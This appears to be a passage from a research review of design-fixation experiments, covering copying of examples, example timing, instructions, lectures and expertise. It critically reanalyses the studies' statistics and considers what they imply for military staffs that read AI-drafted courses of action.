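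Measures of copying, variety and novelty also don't show how good the racks are. If the roof is the best place for a bicycle, Ann has four sensible designs and Ben has one.

Researchers vary in what they mean by "fixation". Downie, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Fixation to Pictorial Examples in Design Problem Solving*, define it as a tendency to copy pictured examples. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, propose a definition based on an unconscious narrowing of the search. Their definition covers sources other than examples and does not require that the result be bad. A report that an example "caused fixation" may therefore refer to any of several outcomes, and often refers only to copying.

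### Replications that depended on who was designing

Terry Purcell and John Gero, then at the University of Sydney, tried to repeat the 1991 results with other designers and other examples. *Design and other types of fixation* (Purcell and Gero, 1996) reviews these experiments and notes that there had been little systematic evidence about whether or when fixation occurs.

The effect proved hard to reproduce. Condoor and LaVoie describe an attempt that found no fixation among architecture and industrial design students who were near the start of their training and saw several solutions to one problem. Another attempt, with advanced mechanical engineering students, did find it. The two groups differed in both discipline and years of training, so this comparison alone cannot show which difference mattered.

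Purcell, Williams, Gero and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, found fixation only when participants from the original discipline, mechanical engineering, saw the original example. In other conditions, apparent fixation was closely related to participants' familiarity with existing designs of that kind. Perttula and Liikkanen conclude more generally from the series that an example fixates designers when it uses principles from their own expertise. These designers mostly took the underlying principle from the example, rather than the look of the drawing.

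The engineers fixated on the example more than the architecture students did, possibly because an engineer recognizes a standard principle, sees at once how to use it, and builds on it, while an architecture student may see only a picture of a rack. One might have expected beginners to fixate more, since they have fewer ideas of their own.

Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, also found the effect in people with no design training. In their first experiment, 89 participants thought aloud while they worked. Members of one group tended to follow a flawed example even though they were given a description of its flaws. Unlike Purcell and Gero's engineers, these participants reproduced physical features of the pictures. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that they did so because they were new to design. If so, expertise shifts what people copy from an example's appearance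 to how it works.

*Design Discipline, Education, and Differences in Perceptual Processing Determine Design Fixation*, a more recent summary of a project involving Gero, reports that pictured examples reliably produce fixation and that mechanical engineers show more of it than product designers. It also reports that seniors are less susceptible than freshmen, which does not fit a simple rule that more training in a field means more copying. The difference between disciplines may come from what each teaches as a normal way to work.

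An AI draft would probably be a familiar kind of example to a military staff. COA-GPT, for instance, built its plans from the forms of maneuver in Army doctrine, which officers study throughout their careers. Purcell and Gero's results suggest that officers would therefore respond more like the mechanical engineers than the architecture students, and would borrow the scheme behind the draft, such as crossing at the bridges, more than its wording or layout.

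### Ideas that would have come first anyway

Perttula and Liikkanen offer a different explanation of why people who see examples produce fewer new kinds of idea. People asked for ideas usually begin with the common ones, which are easiest to recall, and reach the rarer ones later. An example that shows a common idea uses up one the designer would probably have thought of anyway, so he has fewer new ideas to add even though nothing has blocked his search. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

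In the river case, suppose a staff without a draft would think of a bridge crossing, then pontoons, then an air assault. If the staff instead reads a draft for a bridge crossing and adds pontoons and an air assault, it contributes two schemes rather than three, but the commander can still choose among the same three.

To test the explanation, Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to think of devices that would water a house plant for a month while its owner was away. Half the students had four examples to look at: hanging water bags, a melting ice cube, a pot that releases vapor into the soil, and an electric pump with a timer. The other half had a picture of a house plant. Perttula and Liikkanen told the example group not to replicate the examples as such. They then counted the different solutions for four functions: storing the water, regulating it, moving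 it and powering the device.

| Average per student | Saw four examples | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Kinds of solution, all functions together | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Kinds of solution counted as new | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Share of ideas with a separate water tank | 55% | 47% |

Only the difference in new kinds was statistically significant. The example group did not use the examples' solutions reliably more often than the control group, so Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the cause was the examples using up easy ideas, not unconscious copying.

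The drop from 13 to 6 new kinds of solution overstates the difference between the groups. Perttula and Liikkanen define a new kind as one that does not appear in the examples. But the control group scores 13.0 both for all kinds and for new ones, although its members often used a separate tank, a timer or a pump, all of which appear in the examples. They evidently subtracted the examples' solutions only from the group that had seen them. That is a reasonable way to measure what a person adds to a pool that already contains the examples, but it does not show that the person searched less widely, and the two groups were equal when all kinds were counted.

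The finding of no extra copying is also uncertain, because with eight students in a group, a moderate increase could easily go undetected. However, the examples seem to have prompted more than a quarter of the group's new solutions. Of the 47 solutions that were not in the examples, the recordings show that 13 came just after the student referred to an example.

Perttula and Liikkanen cite other evidence that fits their account. In one of their earlier studies, students who had the examples from the start covered fewer new kinds of ideas than students who received them after 20 minutes. Perttula and a different colleague also found that people reproduced examples most when the ideas in them were common. This result is ambiguous, however, because it would also follow from Purcell and Gero's view that familiar principles fixate people.

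Ease of recall cannot explain the 1991 results on its own. The control group could recall the common ideas just as easily, but drew them less often. Ease of recall could explain the difference only if seeing the example made its features easier to recall, in which case the example would still be influencing the search.

Perttula and Liikkanen also argue that much copying is deliberate. A designer who cannot solve a whole problem at once may sensibly keep the tank and pump from an earlier idea and change only how the device measures out the water. Students in the example group openly linked 64 percent of their ideas to earlier ones, and students in the other group linked 57 percent. Such reuse is good practice, but it does not explain the copying of features that break the brief, since nobody has a reason to keep those.

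The sampling effect accounts well for a drop in the number of new ideas, but the copied flaws require some other process, such as inattention or a failure to notice where an idea came from. An experiment on AI drafts would have to count both new schemes and repeated mistakes, because repeating a draft's mistakes harms a staff, whereas producing fewer new schemes may not.

Perttula and Liikkanen suggest several reasons why they found no extra copying, although Jansson and Smith had. They showed people four different examples instead of one and told them not to repeat the examples. Their students also produced about nine ideas each, and fixation may be strongest early in a search and then wear off. Military staffs usually stop after about three courses of action, so in this respect they resemble Jansson and Smith's 1991 participants. If fixation does fade as people produce more ideas, a staff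 may finish before that happens.

### A bridge-building version of the water jars

Neroni and colleagues wanted a design problem with a known better answer, so that they could measure the harm from fixation without a panel of judges. They adapted a computer game in which the player designs a bridge across a river and then drives a train over it to test it. The player can attach the bridge to several anchor points, such as the banks or a rock in midstream, and tries to build the cheapest bridge that will hold the train.

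The ten problems followed Luchins's scheme. On five practice problems, only a bridge that used every anchor point would hold. Four critical problems also allowed a cheaper bridge that left some anchor points out. On the extinction problem, a bridge that used every anchor point would exceed the budget. The 36 people in the analysis all had engineering qualifications. Half worked in Luchins's order, with two critical problems before the extinction problem and two after it. The other half, the control group, started with the extinction problem and did not get the practice problems in a block. Nobody had a time limit, and the best player won a shopping voucher.

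Neroni and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 people in the practiced group failed to find the cheaper approach on the critical problems. Their other figures show that the 15 includes anyone who used the more expensive approach at least once. Five of the 18 found the cheaper approach on both of the first two critical problems. The remaining counts in the table follow from the published test statistics.

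| Use of the dearer approach | Practiced group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People who used it at least once | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Bridges on the four critical problems | 34 of 72 | 13 of 72 |
| Bridges before the extinction problem | 21 of 36 | – |
| Bridges after the extinction problem | 13 of 36 | – |

The effect is clear but weaker than "15 of 18" suggests, because the practiced group built more than half of its critical bridges the cheaper way. As with the water jars, people did better after the extinction problem had forced them to try the alternative. Everyone solved that problem, although the practiced group added and removed more than twice as many pieces in doing so, and one member exclaimed, "This is impossible." The lack of failures is closer to Crooks and McNeil's results after five practice problems than to the much higher failure rate that Luchins found.

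The harm was modest. Over all ten problems, the practiced group's bridges worked but cost an average of $30,077 in the game's money, about 10 percent more than the control group's $27,461. Players who started with a weak bridge and strengthened it also ended up with cheaper bridges than players who started with a sturdy one and trimmed it, and the control group strengthened weak bridges more often. Starting with a complete, working solution and cutting it back may therefore lead to more expensive designs, at least in this game.

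The control group began with the extinction problem, so its members learned immediately that a bridge need not use every anchor point. The difference between the groups may therefore come partly from the harm of practicing one approach and partly from the benefit of an early hint about the other.

### Whether design fixation and the Einstellung effect are the same

Many people treat design fixation and the Einstellung effect as one phenomenon. *Thinking inside the box*, a page from the University of Cambridge's engineering department, uses both names for being stuck in a rut. Neroni and colleagues make the more careful argument that design fixation resembles the Einstellung effect more than it resembles functional fixedness, the failure to see a new use for a familiar object. Their reason is that a fixated designer has trouble imagining a new structure for a known purpose.

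The bridge game experiment by Neroni and colleagues shows that a practiced routine can keep engineers from seeing a better design, as it keeps people solving water-jar problems from seeing a better formula. It does not show that design fixation and the Einstellung effect are the same, because it did not test the effect of a supplied example. The players worked out the more expensive approach themselves and succeeded with it five times, which Neroni and colleagues present as a deliberate contrast with earlier fixation studies. Jansson and Smith's students had only looked at the example they were given, without practicing it or succeeding with it.

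The most likely link between design fixation and the Einstellung effect is that a first idea steers attention, as it did in the chess experiments. An example design could do the same by making some features of a problem stand out. But the fixation studies mostly record finished sketches, so they provide little evidence of what designers focused on while working.

Perttula and Liikkanen suggest using several examples to test why one example narrows later designs. If an example works like a mental set, by imposing a single view of the problem, then two or more very different examples should largely remove the effect by presenting different views. If examples instead make other ideas harder to recall, adding more of them should not help and might make things worse. Students in their own experiment who saw four unlike examples showed no reliable increase in copying, which favors the mental-set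 explanation, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

The bridge game could provide a more direct test. Researchers could show one group of players a finished bridge that uses every anchor point, then give them a critical problem without any practice. A second group would practice the more expensive approach first, and a third would get neither the picture nor the practice. If the picture alone made players miss the cheaper bridge, seeing someone else's solution would have some of the same effect as practice. If only the practiced group missed it, the water-jar results would be a poor guide to what happens when a staff only reads a draft.

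## Conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of examples

Examples can improve designers' ideas as well as narrow them. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 43 design studies. On average, people who saw examples produced more ideas that resembled them and covered fewer kinds of idea, but their ideas were more novel and of higher quality. Quality also tended to rise with the amount of copying. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not show how the loss of variety compares with the gains in novelty and quality.

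An example can reduce the variety of a staff's plans while raising their average novelty. Suppose 20 staffs plan the river crossing without a draft and write three schemes each. Of the 60 schemes, 48 use the bridges, nine use pontoons and three use a ford some miles upstream. If a scheme's novelty is the share of the 60 that use a different method, a bridge scheme scores 0.2, a pontoon scheme 0.85 and a ford scheme 0.95. A staff with two bridge schemes and one pontoon scheme has two kinds of plan and an average novelty of about 0.42. Another staff reads a draft that uses the ford and writes three versions of it, so it has only one kind of plan but an average novelty of 0.95. Sio and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which a single unusual example leads people to stop moving between parts of a problem and search one remote part more deeply.

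Whether copying improves or worsens a design may depend on the quality of the example. People who copy a good design will tend to produce good designs, whereas Jansson and Smith's students drew worse sketches because they copied flaws deliberately included in the example. An AI draft could therefore raise or lower the quality of a staff's plans, depending on how sound it is.

Nobody randomly assigned the 43 studies to use common or unusual examples, so comparisons between conditions are less reliable than the average effects. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily, might also inflate those averages. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The impact of creativity training on creative performance*, reviewed 169 studies in a neighboring field and criticized earlier meta-analyses there for overlooking this problem.

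### The case that examples inspire

One argument for examples comes from a theory of memory called Search for Ideas in Associative Memory, which Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues explain in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*. A person first retrieves a concept from long-term memory along with its features, such as a hotel with rooms, a pool and low prices, and then combines those features into ideas. What he retrieves next depends on the cues in his mind, including his own previous ideas. A concept he has just used is likely to come up again, so left alone he may keep returning to the same few. An example adds an outside cue, which can lead him to something he knew but would not otherwise have thought of.

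In the river case, an officer might know pontoons well but think only of bridges because the order and the map both emphasize bridges. A draft that used pontoons would remind him of that option. The theory also predicts that a badly timed example can interrupt a productive train of thought, so that the person loses the ideas that would have followed.

Some of the evidence that examples can inspire people comes from working companies. *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) summarizes Howard's earlier research on brainstorming sessions in the packaging industry. Ideas from similar past tasks helped participants produce more ideas, and more appropriate ones. Whether the past ideas came from inside or outside the industry made no difference. However, the researchers introduced the past ideas only after 30 minutes of brainstorming,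 so the evidence applies to examples shown after people have done some thinking of their own.

Howard and colleagues also object to treating every resemblance to an example as fixation. A designer may borrow the structure of an old device for a new purpose, or use a familiar behavior to solve an unfamiliar problem. Both are ordinary forms of creativity, but both would raise a copying score. They therefore prefer Jansson and Smith's method of counting copied flaws, which have no use in the new design.

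Perttula and Liikkanen agree that examples often stimulate ideas, but note that earlier experiments had not found enough stimulation to increase the variety of ideas produced over a whole session. This fits the meta-analysis, where the gains were in novelty and quality. Much of the dispute over whether examples inspire or fixate designers is therefore about which outcome matters, since the same example can help a designer produce a better idea but fewer kinds of ideas overall.

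Some of the findings do conflict, though. Howard and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which examples improved the novelty and variety of ideas but slightly reduced their quantity and quality. These results agree with Sio and colleagues on novelty but contradict them on variety and quality. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar design, counts 14 variables that researchers had manipulated and finds that methods and results varied greatly. Yuan and Li (2024), in *Inspiration or Fixation?*, still describe the effect of example solutions on creativity as debated.

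### Common and unusual examples

In an experiment by Perttula and Sipilä, which Perttula and Liikkanen cite, people copied examples most when the ideas in them were common. Familiarity may be one reason. *On the Effective Use of Design by Analogy* notes that a designer is more likely to have come across a common design before, so the example calls up experience the designer already has.

In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) proposed that an example can either fixate or stimulate designers, depending on its type. They used concept-knowledge theory, which describes design as adding properties to a concept step by step. A restrictive property is one people already associate with the thing, such as four wheels on a shopping cart. An expansive property is original, such as a display panel on the cart that the supermarket does not provide.

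In Howard and colleagues' summary of the results, people who saw an expansive example produced more original ideas than a control group with no example, and people who saw a restrictive one produced fewer and less creative ideas than the control group. The type of example changed the direction of the effect as well as its size. Howard and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how the researchers scored an ordinary variation on an original idea. If they counted it as original, anyone who stayed close to the expansive example would have looked creative.

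Howard and colleagues' own experiment offers less support than they claim. They gave 12 teams of four master's students, all with engineering backgrounds, the three problems from the 1991 experiments (the measuring cup, the coffee cup and the bicycle rack), each with a flawed example. They predicted the most copying on the bicycle rack, whose example they considered the most restrictive, and they report that the first session confirmed this. But in their counts for that session, the measuring cup had the most copied flaws per design (1.11), followed by the bicycle rack (1.00) and the coffee cup (0.46). The three tasks also differed in many ways besides how original their examples were.

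A draft that adds a smoke screen to a bridge crossing would be restrictive in this sense, and one that sends the division across on captured river barges would be expansive. Drafts built from doctrinal forms of maneuver, like COA-GPT's, would probably be mostly restrictive, and Agogué and colleagues found fixation with restrictive examples.

### One example or several

Sio and colleagues found that examples improved novelty and quality more when people saw fewer of them. The best results came from a single uncommon example. This seems to conflict with Perttula and Liikkanen's suggestion that several very different examples should prevent a designer from settling on one view of the problem.

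The two claims concern different outcomes, so both could be right. Several unlike examples might reduce fixation on any one of them, while a single unusual example might encourage a person to develop an original idea in depth. The plant-watering experiment cannot test this because it had no group that saw just one device. The meta-analysis found the advantage of a single example by comparing different studies, which may also have differed in other ways, including how unusual their examples were.

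The number of drafts may matter less than how much they differ. Three AI drafts that use the northern bridges, the southern bridges and both give a staff only one view of the problem, whereas drafts for a bridge crossing, a pontoon crossing and an air assault give it three. The staff might have little to add to these more varied drafts, but the commander would have distinct options to choose from.

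### When the example arrives

Early examples appear to narrow a search more than late ones. Perttula and Liikkanen's comparison of examples given at the start with examples given after 20 minutes suggests this, although the sampling effect may explain some of the difference.

People may also make better use of an example after they have struggled with a problem. Siangliulue and colleagues describe an experiment by Tseng and colleagues that used examples only distantly related to the problem. Participants benefited more from seeing the examples during a break, after substantial work, than before they began. Moss and colleagues found a similar advantage for hints that came after people had left a problem unsolved. The proposed explanation is that an unsolved problem stays open in memory, so people more readily notice how new material bears on it.

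In an experiment by Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, by contrast, early or repeated examples made people's ideas more creative, but late ones did not. They showed the examples at fixed times, however, and Siangliulue and colleagues suspected that examples work best when a person has run out of ideas, which happens at different times for different people.

To test this, Siangliulue and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had 15 minutes to think of products that could use a fabric that displays images. One group saw three new examples whenever they stopped typing for 30 seconds. A second could request examples, a third saw them at the start and every three minutes after that, and a fourth saw none.

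| When examples appeared | Participants | Average ideas per person |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 seconds without typing | 28 | 13.8 |
| On request | 19 | 10.9 |
| Never | 25 | 10.9 |
| At the start and every three minutes | 25 | 8.8 |

Timing had a statistically significant effect overall (p = 0.025), but only the groups in the top and bottom rows differed reliably from each other. The researchers also claim in their abstract that examples at regular intervals led to fewer ideas than no examples. The average was lower with examples at regular intervals, but the difference was not significant.

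Other Mechanical Turk workers rated the ideas for novelty. Participants who requested examples produced more novel ideas than those who saw no examples or saw them when idle. They also borrowed more from the examples than the idle group did, so copying and novelty rose together, as in the meta-analysis.

The result for requested examples is less secure than it looks. Siangliulue and colleagues excluded seven of the 26 people in that group because they had asked for examples only once or not at all, and so might not have understood the option. But those who remained were willing to seek out ideas, and might have been more inventive anyway. The groups could also have seen different numbers of examples, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing.

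The findings on early examples conflict, again perhaps because the studies measured different things. Perttula and Liikkanen counted kinds of idea, while Kulkarni and colleagues assessed creativity, so an early example could have reduced variety and still raised creativity. The evidence on variety suggests that a draft is most likely to narrow planners' ideas if it arrives before mission analysis, but the evidence on creativity is divided.

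### How finished the example looks

A detailed example can reduce the number of ideas people record without stopping them from thinking of any. *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues, 2018) points out that examples also show people how much detail to put into their answers. A person who sees an annotated sketch may draw annotated sketches too, which takes longer than writing a few words, so he records fewer ideas before time runs out.

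They checked this by reanalyzing three earlier experiments. In one, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways to avoid replacing a child's bicycle as the child grows. All received instructions to sketch and annotate their ideas, but only 27 also saw an example, an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle with interchangeable parts. Two raters scored each idea from 1 to 5 for detail. In two of the three experiments, people who saw no example recorded more ideas overall and more ideas in words alone, while those who saw one produced more detailed ideas.

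Some of the narrowing in experiments with detailed examples could come from the extra time it takes to draw and label an idea rather than write it in words. If writing an idea takes one minute and drawing and labelling it takes two and a half, one person can record ten ideas in ten minutes while another records only four. A researcher who counts kinds of idea may then find less variety in the second person's work, since four ideas cannot belong to more than four kinds. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether people who produce more ideas end up with better ones, so producing fewer is not necessarily harmful.

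The same thing could happen to a staff that has about ten hours to develop courses of action. If a one-page sketch takes an hour and a fully worked plan takes five, officers who match the detail of a finished draft have time for only two plans instead of ten sketches. They might still be able to think of the other eight. A commander could counter this by asking for rough sketches first, but that would help much less if the officers could not think of alternatives.

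This evidence doesn't show whether a polished picture causes more fixation than a rough one. The picture of the modular bicycle was a sketch, and the experiment compared it with no picture, not with a photograph or a partial drawing.

### Why some warnings work and others do not

Telling people that an example is flawed seems to help less than telling them what to avoid. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that describing the flaws was not enough unless they also told participants not to repeat them. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, by Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, reviews this result and one by Yilmaz and colleagues, who reduced copying by telling people not to reproduce the examples.

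Other instructions have failed to reduce copying. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked people to invent toys and imaginary creatures. They told one group that the examples restricted creativity and that its ideas should be different. They told another that the examples were great ideas and that it should produce similar ones without copying them exactly. A third group saw the examples without special instructions, and a fourth saw no examples. All three groups that saw examples used more of the examples' features than the group that saw none. Asking for similar ideas increased copying, but asking for different ones did not reduce it. Smith and colleagues concluded that participants copied because they could not forget the examples, not because they thought they were supposed to copy them.

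This fits with the chess players who looked for a faster win while their eyes returned to the familiar one. A person told to be different still has no guidance on where else to look, but a person told to avoid a particular flaw can check for it and cross it out, even if it keeps coming to mind. However, specific instructions do not always work, since Jansson and Smith's students repeated features that their instructions had ruled out. Perttula and Sipilä also found repetition after telling people not to reproduce the examples as they were.

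Keeping the example in view may help people follow such instructions. Perttula and Liikkanen cite a study by Landau and colleagues in which people conformed less when the procedure made them pay more attention to where their ideas came from. One change that helped involved the physical presence of the examples. A designer who relies on memory may mistake a borrowed feature for his own, but with the example in front of him he can compare it with his sketch.

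Vasconcelos and colleagues also criticized the instructions in the 1993 experiments, which neither required nor forbade copying. They used the bicycle problem to test stricter instructions on 303 participants. In the first part, they divided 168 first-year engineering students into six groups of 28. One group saw no example. The other five saw the modular bicycle. One of these five received no instruction about using its features, and the others received instructions ranging from "make sure you do not use" them to "make sure you use" them. Students had three minutes to think and ten minutes to record their ideas. The remaining 135 participants followed the same procedure with an example based on a different concept.

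Groups encouraged to use the example's features used many of them. Groups discouraged from using them, however strictly, used no fewer than the group given no instruction. But they also used no more than students who had never seen the example, so there may have been little copying for the warning to prevent. Students might have thought of modular bicycles without the example, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that common features can make copying scores misleading.

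Seeing the example affected the number and types of ideas the students had, and the instructions made no difference to either. So even a strict order not to copy did not undo the example's influence on the search for ideas. Students encouraged to use parts of the example took more structural features than conceptual ones, whereas Purcell and Gero's engineers mostly took principles. Perhaps students who must use parts of an example look for concrete parts they can recognize, while designers who borrow unintentionally are more likely to keep the underlying idea.

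A commander who tells his staff to start from the AI draft is giving the kind of instruction that most clearly increased copying. A note at the bottom of the draft asking for original thinking resembles the instructions that had no effect in the 1993 experiments.

Howard and colleagues tried teaching people about fixation instead. Their 12 teams worked on one problem for 20 minutes, attended a lecture on design fixation, and then worked on a second problem. Before a third problem, they learned the "bad ideas" method, in which people deliberately invent terrible ideas and look for ways to make them good. Different teams did the problems in different orders, so each figure below for a single task comes from four teams.

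| Copied flaws per design | Before the lecture | After the lecture | With the "bad ideas" method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All tasks | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The teams copied fewer flaws on every task after the lecture. The total fell from 76 in 86 designs to 48 in 89, a drop that Howard and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.025). The teams copied more flaws again in the last session, either because they were tired or because the "bad ideas" method took up their time.

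The lecture may explain the improvement, but so might practice, because every team attended the lecture between the first and second sessions and there was no comparison group without it. The teams also counted their own flaws at the end, when they knew what the lecture was supposed to achieve. The p-value depends on the measure used. A paired test on each team's published results gives about 0.09 for flaws per design and about 0.04 for the number of flaws. Flaws per design fell in eight teams, rose in three and stayed the same in one.

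The paper also gives two inconsistent task orders. The order in its appendix reproduces the reported totals, but the schedule in its method section swaps the first two sessions, which would mean that flaws *increased* after the lecture. The appendix is probably correct, because Howard and colleagues describe the bicycle rack's high score as a first-session result, which fits only the appendix's order.

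If the improvement is real, it is probably because students became more suspicious of the examples and checked their sketches against the brief. Such checking would catch a leaking cup but would not necessarily suggest another kind of cup, and Howard and colleagues did not count the different kinds. They found that teams with more ideas had fewer copied flaws per design. They acknowledge that producing more ideas might have reduced fixation, or less fixated teams might have had more ideas.

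| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an example rather than none | More copying and less variety, but more novelty and higher quality | Fairly strong, from 43 pooled studies; Hernandez and colleagues disagree on variety and quality |
| A common example rather than an unusual one | More copying and fewer original ideas | Moderate; several results agree, but the task comparison by Howard and colleagues does not clearly support them |
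| One example rather than several | More novelty and higher quality; effect on copying unclear | Weak to moderate, because it rests on comparisons between studies |
| An example at the start rather than later | Less variety; effect on creativity disputed | Moderate for variety; Kulkarni and colleagues conflict with Tseng and colleagues on the benefits of early examples |
| Examples on request | More novelty than with no examples | Weak, from one online experiment that excluded some participants |
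| A detailed example rather than none | Fewer and more detailed ideas | Moderate, from two of three reanalyzed experiments; no test of polish itself |
| Encouragement to use the example | More copying | Fairly strong, since the 1993 and bicycle experiments agree |
| Instructions not to copy | Less copying in some experiments and no change in others | Conflicting; no sign of greater variety |
| A lecture on fixation | Fewer copied flaws; effect on variety unknown | Weak, from 12 teams with no separate control group |

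## Fixation among experienced designers and in teams

Most participants in design fixation experiments are students who work alone for an hour or less, as Crilly points out. A military staff is a team of professionals that may plan for two days. Experienced people know more alternatives and can recognize a bad example, and colleagues might notice what one person misses. But people with the same training may all find the same example convincing. Jansson and Smith's fourth study, which later researchers seldom mention, found fixation among professional designers too.

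### Engineering professors and a peanut sheller

For *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) gave a design problem to 31 academics at a 2008 workshop on innovation. Most were engineering faculty who taught or studied design, and many had also worked in industry.

The participants had 45 minutes to think of as many devices as possible for shelling peanuts quickly without electricity in places like Haiti and West Africa. There was a prize for the most solutions. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, although they later moved a few to replace absentees. Nine people received only the problem. Twelve also saw a drawing of a gasoline-powered press that crushed the shells. The other ten saw the press along with some aids: a list of the device's functions, words for similar tasks such as "husk" and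 "peel," a list of natural energy sources and a short calculation.

The press was a poor solution because it was complex, expensive to make and likely to damage the nuts. Linsey and colleagues thought these faults should be obvious to anyone with a graduate degree in engineering.

| Measure | Press alone, compared with no example | Press alone, compared with press plus aids |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | Fewer (p < 0.02) | Fewer, but not significantly |
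| Share of the press's eight features used at least once | Higher (p = 0.02) | Higher (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a gasoline engine | Higher (no separate p-value) | Higher (p < 0.08) |
| Kinds of energy source | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.09) |

The professors clearly copied the example, but the evidence that they also narrowed their search is weaker. Linsey and colleagues conclude that the press reduced the range of energy sources people considered, although the difference from the group with no example was not significant. The drop in the number of ideas is also hard to interpret. According to a later paper by two members of the group, which describes the same measure, ideas that reused parts of the example did not count. A professor who spent ten minutes improving the press would therefore have scored low on ideas and high on copying for the same behavior.

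Nobody rated how well the finished designs would work, so the experiment did not measure harm directly. The extra gasoline engines suggest some harm, since fuel adds to the cost of a machine meant for poor communities.

The aids seem to have helped, although most of those comparisons are not significant at the usual 0.05 level. They also included a list of energy sources, so people who used wind or running water may have been copying from better material. Giving a staff the AI draft together with a list of ways to cross a river might help in the same way, at least with the methods on the list.

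### What the professors noticed

Afterwards, both groups that had seen the press agreed that it had influenced them. Those without the aids tended to think the influence was positive, while those with the aids were unsure, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Linsey and colleagues conclude that even people who study design do not know when poor information is fixating them.

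That conclusion goes a little too far. The professors did notice an influence, and the researchers call it negative because it came with fewer ideas and more borrowed features. Nobody scored quality, so a professor who thought the drawing had helped him design a better machine could have been right. Examples improved quality on average in Sio and colleagues' meta-analysis. Still, the survey is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions. An officer may sincerely report that a draft helped him without knowing which alternatives he would have considered on his own.

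### Whether experience protects people

In *Understanding Fixation* (2011), Viswanathan and Linsey gave the same problem, press and aids to 19 final-year undergraduates and compared them with the academics. The academics had more ideas in all three conditions, and even those who had seen only the press had more than students who had never seen it (p < 0.04). A fixated expert may therefore still consider more options than a beginner who is not fixated.

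Viswanathan and Linsey also conclude that experts fixate more than novices, but their data do not support this. Academics and students did not differ reliably in their use of the press's features in any condition. Students who had not seen the press drew most of its features anyway, so seeing the drawing could hardly have raised students' scores much. Different raters scored the two groups, and their counts of borrowed features differed by 55 percent in an agreement check. The researchers acknowledge that this could have biased the comparison. Also, only the academics were competing for a prize.

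In a later dissertation, *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, Cherickal Viswanathan (2012) reports that experts and novices reused the example's features to the same extent. The most defensible conclusion is that experience gave people more ideas without making them copy less.

These academics were experts in design but not in peanut machinery. Officers are experts in the kind of plan that an AI drafts, which might make fixation worse. Viswanathan and Linsey cite an experiment by Wiley on a word-association task that called for unusual connections. Baseball experts kept thinking of baseball terms and did worse than people who knew little about the game. Among chess experts, too, only the strongest reliably resisted a familiar move.

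### What practicing designers report

Crilly interviewed thirteen professional designers for *Fixation and creativity in concept development* (2015). The designers thought the project, client, team, organizational culture and the way they worked could all encourage or discourage fixation. In their view, past failures made designers more fixated, and experience with varied solutions made them less so. They also said recognizing and reflecting on an episode of fixation helped them guard against the next one.

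If a past failure can bias people against an approach, an officer whose pontoon crossing went badly in one exercise might dismiss pontoons in the next, even if the river is calmer and the enemy's guns are out of range. The chess specialists who kept dismissing a good pawn advance made the same kind of mistake.

*Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) reviews accounts of actual projects. The most detailed is Ron Hickman's story of the Workmate, a folding workbench that sold in the tens of millions. Hickman made his first version from two wooden beams and attached a traditional vice to one of them. While looking for a way to clamp tools between the beams, he noticed that they resembled the jaws of the vice. If one of them could move, the whole bench top would be a vice. But this went so strongly against convention that he abandoned the idea, and his next prototype had two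 fixed beams with a third moving between them. He got rid of the traditional vice only later, having thought of the better design well before he was willing to accept it.

In another case, the industrial designer Kenneth Grange was trying to make a high-speed train more aerodynamic and questioned why it needed buffers. Buffers are useful for shunting separate carriages, but this train would stay permanently coupled. The chief engineer acknowledged that his side had overlooked this. The engineers were used to building locomotives and carriages separately, and had never made a complete train of this kind. Out of habit they had included buffers, which compromised the design, and only Grange, who had a different job, noticed.

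Designers offer advice on avoiding such habits. James Dyson, who developed the cyclone vacuum cleaner, questions the value of expertise at the start of a project. Gordon Murray, a racing car designer, recommends designing things as though for the first time. The engineer Carver Mead avoids discussing a problem at first, because the established language leads to the same solutions. Mead's approach would be hard for a military staff to follow, since officers depend on the shared language of doctrine to coordinate their work.

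Crilly also found that accomplished designers often develop one or a few concepts in depth instead of exploring widely. Designers can evidently do excellent work while considering few options, although the ones in this study chose which options to pursue and had usually spent a long time on the problem.

### Why interviews cannot measure fixation

Designers can describe only the episodes of fixation they noticed. Hickman could describe his because he eventually gave up the traditional vice. If he had kept it, he might have remembered the project as a sensible improvement to an ordinary workbench. Interviews therefore miss the most complete cases, in which designers never overcame their fixation.

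The project accounts have other biases, since they mostly come from successful designers looking back, some of whom had a reason to emphasize the obstacles. Hickman gave one of his accounts to an institute of patent attorneys. As Crilly explains, an inventor who overcomes a prejudice shared by other experts has a stronger claim to an inventive step. Hickman's story may still be true, and his surviving prototypes support the sequence of designs, but they can't show how reluctant he felt.

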